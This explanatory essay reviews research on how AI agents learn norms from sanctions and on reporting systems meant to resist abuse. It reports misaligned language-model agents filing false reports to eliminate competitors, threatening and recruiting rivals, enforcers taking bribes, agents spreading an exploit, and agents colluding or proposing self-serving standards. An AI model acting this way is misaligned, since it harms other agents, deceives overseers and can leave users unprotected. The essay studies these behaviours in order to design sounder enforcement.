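When observers know that an enforcer is paid to punish, they can treat the punishment as weaker evidence of a norm, but honest enforcers can then lose trust too. *Profitable Third-Party Punishment Destabilizes Cooperation* reports eight experiments in which paying third parties to punish immediately reduced cooperation. The targets distrusted the punishers and came to see social norms in terms of self-interest.

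Coordination is a more serious problem because the learner multiplies the evidence from different bystanders as if each had decided independently. Five independent sanctions would favour a norm by about 250,000 to 1. But if one company runs all five agents and has told them to punish, the five sanctions reflect a single decision. Suppose the learner assumes that, if there is no norm, there is still a 1% chance that the bystanders are working together and would each punish 60% of the time. Then no number of sanctions can raise the odds of a norm more than 100-fold, so a learner that began 5% sure of the norm could never become more than 84% sure.

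The comparison can also miss real norms. Owners benefit from punishing theft, so a learner can tell little from their sanctions about whether the rest of the group condemns it. The learner can sometimes solve this problem by watching which rivals an agent spares. If self-interest would lead the agent to attack every rival, but it attacks only those that break a certain rule, then self-interest is a poor explanation. This doesn't work when self-interest and the rule would lead the agent to punish the same acts. For example, an agent that prefers red berries gains nothing by zapping agents that plant red, so sparing them doesn't show that the group has a norm about colour.

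Some sanctions have causes other than a norm or a calculation of gain. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) calls it naive to assume that sanctions reveal what a group expects, since many come from errors, delayed reactions, revenge or retaliation for earlier punishment. If such causes raised the rate at which bystanders sanction without a norm from 5% to 20%, each sanction would favour the norm by only 3 to 1.

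### When the group takes over a private sanction

The hardest case is when the learners' mistake changes the group. Suppose the sixteenth agent has pushed the classifiers past their threshold. The other fifteen then earn a bonus for zapping the act, so they learn to zap it. Soon most of the punishers in the record are agents that lose nothing from the act. Averaging by agent and taking the median would both indicate a norm, and so would the likelihood ratio if the learner counts the fifteen as bystanders.

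The early learners were wrong to see a norm in sanctions that served one agent's private interest, but they created a norm by acting on that belief. Later learners who see a norm would be right by Leibo and colleagues' definition, because a pattern of sanctioning can become a convention whatever led the first agent to punish.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan observed a similar process without any punishment. They put together three learners that began with no belief in any particular rule. Each sometimes tried following rules that it only suspected existed, and the others took this as evidence that the rules did exist. The three converged on shared rules, many of them pointless, and a ban on moving while facing east was among the most common.

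A newcomer to the sixteen-agent group would have good evidence of what the others will punish next, but much weaker evidence that fifteen agents had each found something wrong with the act, because all their sanctions trace back to one source. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that only wants to avoid penalties, but a designer deciding whether the rule deserves support would need to check the order of events, especially whether the fifteen began punishing before or after the sixteenth agent's sanctions filled the record.

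People don't always copy in this way. Radkani and colleagues showed participants an authority that harshly punished the same act on four consecutive days. Participants who were at first unsure about the act but trusted the authority came to agree with those who already thought it wrong. Participants who initially thought it harmless stayed about 2 points away from that second group on a seven-point scale, and these two groups also came to disagree about whether the authority cared about justice. A CNM agent has no such opinion of the punisher that could keep it from copying.

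No published experiment appears to have paired a shaper with norm learners, so it is unknown whether a shaper would learn to plant a rule deliberately. The partners in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* were all naive learners, and NormGym has no agents that punish for private gain. The false reports that Ye and Steinhardt study come closest, although they are meant to remove a rival rather than to change what the remaining agents think the rules are.

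A shaper would have good reason to try, because norm learners that adopted its rule would do the punishing for it, whereas it has to keep sanctioning a naive learner itself. A direct test could place a shaper that prefers red in a group of CNM agents, count how often the field turns red, and compare that with runs in which an ordinary learner with the same preference replaces the shaper. Running the test once with the shaper arriving before the classifiers freeze and once with it arriving after would also show whether early sanctions have a lasting effect.

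## Enforcement systems that agents turn against rivals, and designs that resist it

A shaper that wants norm learners to punish on its behalf first has to teach them a rule. Where an authority acts on accusations, it is easier for an agent to report a rival and have the authority punish that rival. The fourth view therefore treats enforcement as a design problem. A well-designed system acts on self-interested accusations when they are true and makes false ones useless. Ye and Steinhardt built five such systems and measured how often each one removed the wrong agents.

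### Three competitions with a reporting system

In the marketing game, 16 to 64 language-model agents each advertise a product. Sixty-four simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the chatbot game, pairs of agents answer the same request, and the one that wins more of five simulated votes gets 1 point. In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The stock regrows after each harvest, but the game ends for everyone if it falls below 100.

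Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and the United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Each game lasts up to 15 rounds, and they ran every setting with eight random seeds.

They made half the agents misaligned, either by fine-tuning or by prompting. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case bad advice and insecure computer code. These examples have nothing to do with the three games, but earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The prompts ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. To match, the other half of the agents were either fine-tuned on good advice and secure code or given a friendly prompt. Another language model judged afterwards which agents had broken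 the rules. A stronger judge agreed with its verdicts on 81–89% of the agents and found that it tended to miss violations.

### When a false report pays

In the simplest system, any report removes its target. The fine-tuned misaligned agents used this against their competitors in the marketing and chatbot games, filing a much higher share of false reports than the good agents did. As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the misaligned agents to abuse the system. Only they wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, and in rare cases they threatened rivals or tried to recruit other agents to report those rivals.

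In the fishery, the same kind of agent made mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what the accuser gains. A marketing agent gains votes when any competitor is removed, honest or not. In the fishery, an agent gains most by removing whoever is emptying the lake. The lake can regrow at most 225 fish a round, or about 19 per agent if 12 agents share them equally, so an agent that takes 100 uses up nearly half of the group's sustainable catch.

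These accurate reports served the group, but they are weak evidence that the reporting agents cared about the rule. Misaligned agents broke the rules more often than good agents in the fishery too, so an agent that applied the rule to others might well be breaking it itself. Their reports were honest because the offence hurt the agent reporting it. A designer could therefore give the power to report to those harmed by a violation, although a victim may also have a grudge.

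The prompted agents show how easily this alignment of interests fails. When Ye and Steinhardt's only instruction to agents was to win aggressively, those agents filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the fine-tuned ones did, and most agents were gone within three rounds. Accurate reports were still more profitable than false ones, but an agent has to work that out before its self-interest can benefit the group.

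The abuse also appeared with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing game, it grew when the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the simplest system Naive. In their second design, Checked, a small language model called the verifier reviews what the accused agent did in the last three rounds. The system removes the accused only if the verifier is confident that the agent broke a rule. This blocks many false reports, but a liar faces no penalty and can try again in the next round. Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report, so it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

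The other two designs keep a record of each reporter. In RepVote, an agent's reputation is

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v counts its reports that the verifier upheld and f those it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier looks at the case only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor record needs support from others or several attempts. This goes further than counting sanctioners instead of sanctions, because an agent that is often wrong loses influence however rarely it reports.

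An agent can still mix true reports with false ones to keep its reputation up. EscRepVote makes this harder by increasing the penalty with each false report:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k set to 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of 3/6, or 0.50, under RepVote and 3/(4 + 9), or about 0.23, under EscRepVote. Two reports from agents with the first score would trigger a check, but three would be needed from agents with the second. The difference is larger when an agent tries to recover. To get back to 2/3 after two false reports, it needs four valid reports in total under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote.

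Ye and Steinhardt calculate how often an agent can lie without falling below its starting reputation. Under RepVote, it can make a third of its reports false indefinitely, or 100 in 300. Under EscRepVote, the number of lies it can tell grows only with the square root of the number of reports, and it can tell only 9 in 300 reports.

### No design wins everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt compared the designs by tracking the shares of rule-breakers and rule-followers each had removed as the rounds went on. They turned these shares into a score on which 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned agents and for those explicitly prompted to abuse reports.

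| Design | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Chatbot, told to abuse | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
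| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of misaligned agent. Backfire came first more often, in five settings compared with EscRepVote's four, because it removes liars directly and works very well when there are many of them. But it also had the lowest score of any design, 0.72 in the chatbot game with fine-tuned agents, where honest mistakes and verifier errors led to the removal of good agents. EscRepVote is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will take part.

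Some of these differences may be noise. In the marketing game with fine-tuned agents, the standard version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the main experiment, which used eight seeds, but 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k with four seeds. That shift is larger than many of the gaps between designs. In the four-seed test, k = 3 was the best value in six of nine settings.

The mathematical results are firmer, but they cover only one agent that lies at a steady rate, not agents that adjust to their current reputation or coordinate with others. The simulations also simplify real platforms by dividing agents into good and bad, when many real agents would probably be honest until a lie became profitable enough.

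These systems also do little to teach anyone. Agents can see who has been removed, but not who reported whom or which reports the verifier upheld. The system protects good agents by ignoring or removing liars, but gives liars little feedback to learn from. Clearer feedback might not help much. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten language-model agents in which victims and witnesses could report crimes. One agent, instructed in its profile to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also later committed crimes against agents that had reported them, which gives honest agents a reason to stay silent.

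### When the judge has a stake

Even when reputation determines which reports get checked, the verifier still decides who is guilty. In Ye and Steinhardt's games, the verifier gains nothing from its verdicts. It is a very small model, so checking takes little compute, but Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive it directly.

A dishonest judge is worse than a weak one. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. When that organisation cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about crimes by its own members. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, none of the same false reports succeeded. The researchers scripted the cheating and designed the record system they were testing, so the experiment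 illustrates the danger better than it measures how well the shared record would withstand an inventive attacker.

Agents can also corrupt an enforcer that starts out impartial. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which four members and a leader decide how much to put into a common fund. The leader can fine members, and members can privately offer the leader payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined members that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they did. When leaders were told to put the group's earnings first, these averages fell to 2.3 and 0.7. In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, members rarely offered payments and leaders did not reward them for it, but the leaders' heavy fines cancelled out much of the gain from cooperation.

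One possible remedy is to publish the record of contributions, offers and fines. Baltaji and Varshney tested it by adding a member that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point a round. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, adding this member reduced total earnings by 15–19% when the record was private and by 20–26% when it was public. One plausible reason is that the others learned from the public record that a small payment buys protection. An agent that learns from sanctions would draw the same conclusion, which would be correct for that group.

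### Leaving punishment to volunteers

A group could avoid depending on a judge by letting its members punish each other directly, if enough of them are willing to do so even when it leaves them worse off.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would accept that cost. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups. Each group had a common fund that grew by 60% before the members split it equally. One group also gave each member another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three from the target.

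Each member would need to punish only a little if they all shared the work. When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, but a single punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
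|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The most cooperative model contributed as much as people did, but it used rewards almost exclusively. Cooperation that depends on rewards may not survive an agent that collects them and contributes nothing, and these groups had little practice in stopping such an agent. Models trained to reason at length before answering (o1-mini and o3-mini in the table) generally contributed less. In o1-mini's groups, 69% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, and the model often gave maximising its own payoff as the reason.

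The researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round, which made targeted enforcement harder than usual. An agent could see that another agent had held back but could not recognise the offender later. The experiments also date from early 2025, and later evidence weakens the contrast between the two kinds of model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first.

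Agents also sometimes punish the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models contributed slightly less when given the option to punish, and those that contributed more were punished more.

### Agreements in place of accusations

Tewolde and colleagues compared arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile without relying on accusations. They had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in every combination of partners.

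One arrangement was a contract, which moves points between players according to what they do. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If the players agree that a lone defector pays its victim 2, each player does better by cooperating, which then brings 2 while defecting brings 1, whatever the other player does.

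Another was a mediator, which plays for any player that delegates its decision. It might cooperate if both players have delegated and defect if only one has, so that nobody can exploit a player for delegating. Two others were repeating the game with the same partner, and reputation, in which players change partners but see each new partner's past moves.

In the scores below, 0 is what players would get if everyone defected, and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

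| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the histories of past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, though the strongest form of that result requires the fuller version of reputation. But reputation did badly in practice, and the fuller histories made it worse. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. Reputation may have helped so much more in Ye and Steinhardt's systems because a formula turns each agent's history into a number, so no agent has to interpret it.

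Contracts and mediators prevent false reports because the system observes every move and applies the terms automatically. This works when there are few possible moves and their meaning is clear. But whether an advertisement deceives its readers is a matter of judgement, so somebody would have to decide when a contract's penalty for deception applies. Agents could then make false claims of breach.

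Another advantage of these arrangements is that the agents write the terms. Each player proposed a contract or a mediator, all voted, and each could then decline to use the winning proposal. In most games, at least one proposal had everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. But approval did not guarantee an equal share of the gain. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

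### Whose rule the system enforces

Ye and Steinhardt's agents have no say in their rules, which the designers fixed in advance. Every score measures how accurately a system enforces those rules. A platform could add a rule that protects only its own profits, and EscRepVote would enforce it just as efficiently. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, punishment fails unless enough members choose to join in, which gives those members some power over the rule. Under EscRepVote, a single report and the verifier's agreement are enough, so a rule that nearly every agent rejects can still lead to removals. An observer reading the resulting record could mistake the platform's policy for the group's verdict. The tests for a group norm would not easily reveal the mistake, because uninvolved agents may file the reports and the same rule may apply to everyone.

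Fixing the rule also means that agents can be penalised for sincere disagreement about how it applies. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues consider communities such as Wikipedia, where members judge whether behaviour meets accepted standards and can legitimately disagree about borderline cases. In Ye and Steinhardt's designs, the verifier settles such cases. Reputation measures agreement with the verifier, and honesty only indirectly, so an agent that sincerely reads a rule more strictly than the verifier builds up the same record as one that lies.

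Escalating penalties make this worse over time. Suppose the verifier rejects one in 20 reports from an honest agent. After 1,000 reports, the agent's reputation would be about 0.95 under RepVote but only 0.20 under EscRepVote, which is lower than the reputation of the agent with one valid report and two lies. This hardly matters in a 15-round game, but on a permanent platform the most active honest reporters would gradually lose influence unless old mistakes expired.

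A fixed rule can also go out of date. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that members come and go and their values change, so norms that once suited a group stop fitting it unless someone revises them. A verifier that keeps applying the original text cannot detect the mismatch.

Agents can sometimes detect false accusations without a central verifier. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents shared public comments about each other's conduct. Two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared reports and discounted the invented ones. Some agents also object to misconduct without any formal system. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind's mathematics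 agents in which 9% used an exploit to cheat and 24% raised the alarm, proposed fixes or boycotted the cheats. The exploit still spread through the group in 27 minutes.

Standards that agents choose for themselves can be biased too. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic study in which rival agents agreed to settle a conflict by a tournament, and one proposed supposedly objective criteria that favoured its own strengths.

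A designer's rule can also protect people outside the group. In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing game, those people are the users who read the advertisements, and the marketing agents might settle on a norm of tolerating each other's deceptions. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, since agents that cooperate well with each other may be colluding against everyone else. If the agents wrote the rules, the sanctions would be more truly their own, but the users would have only the protection the agents chose to give them.
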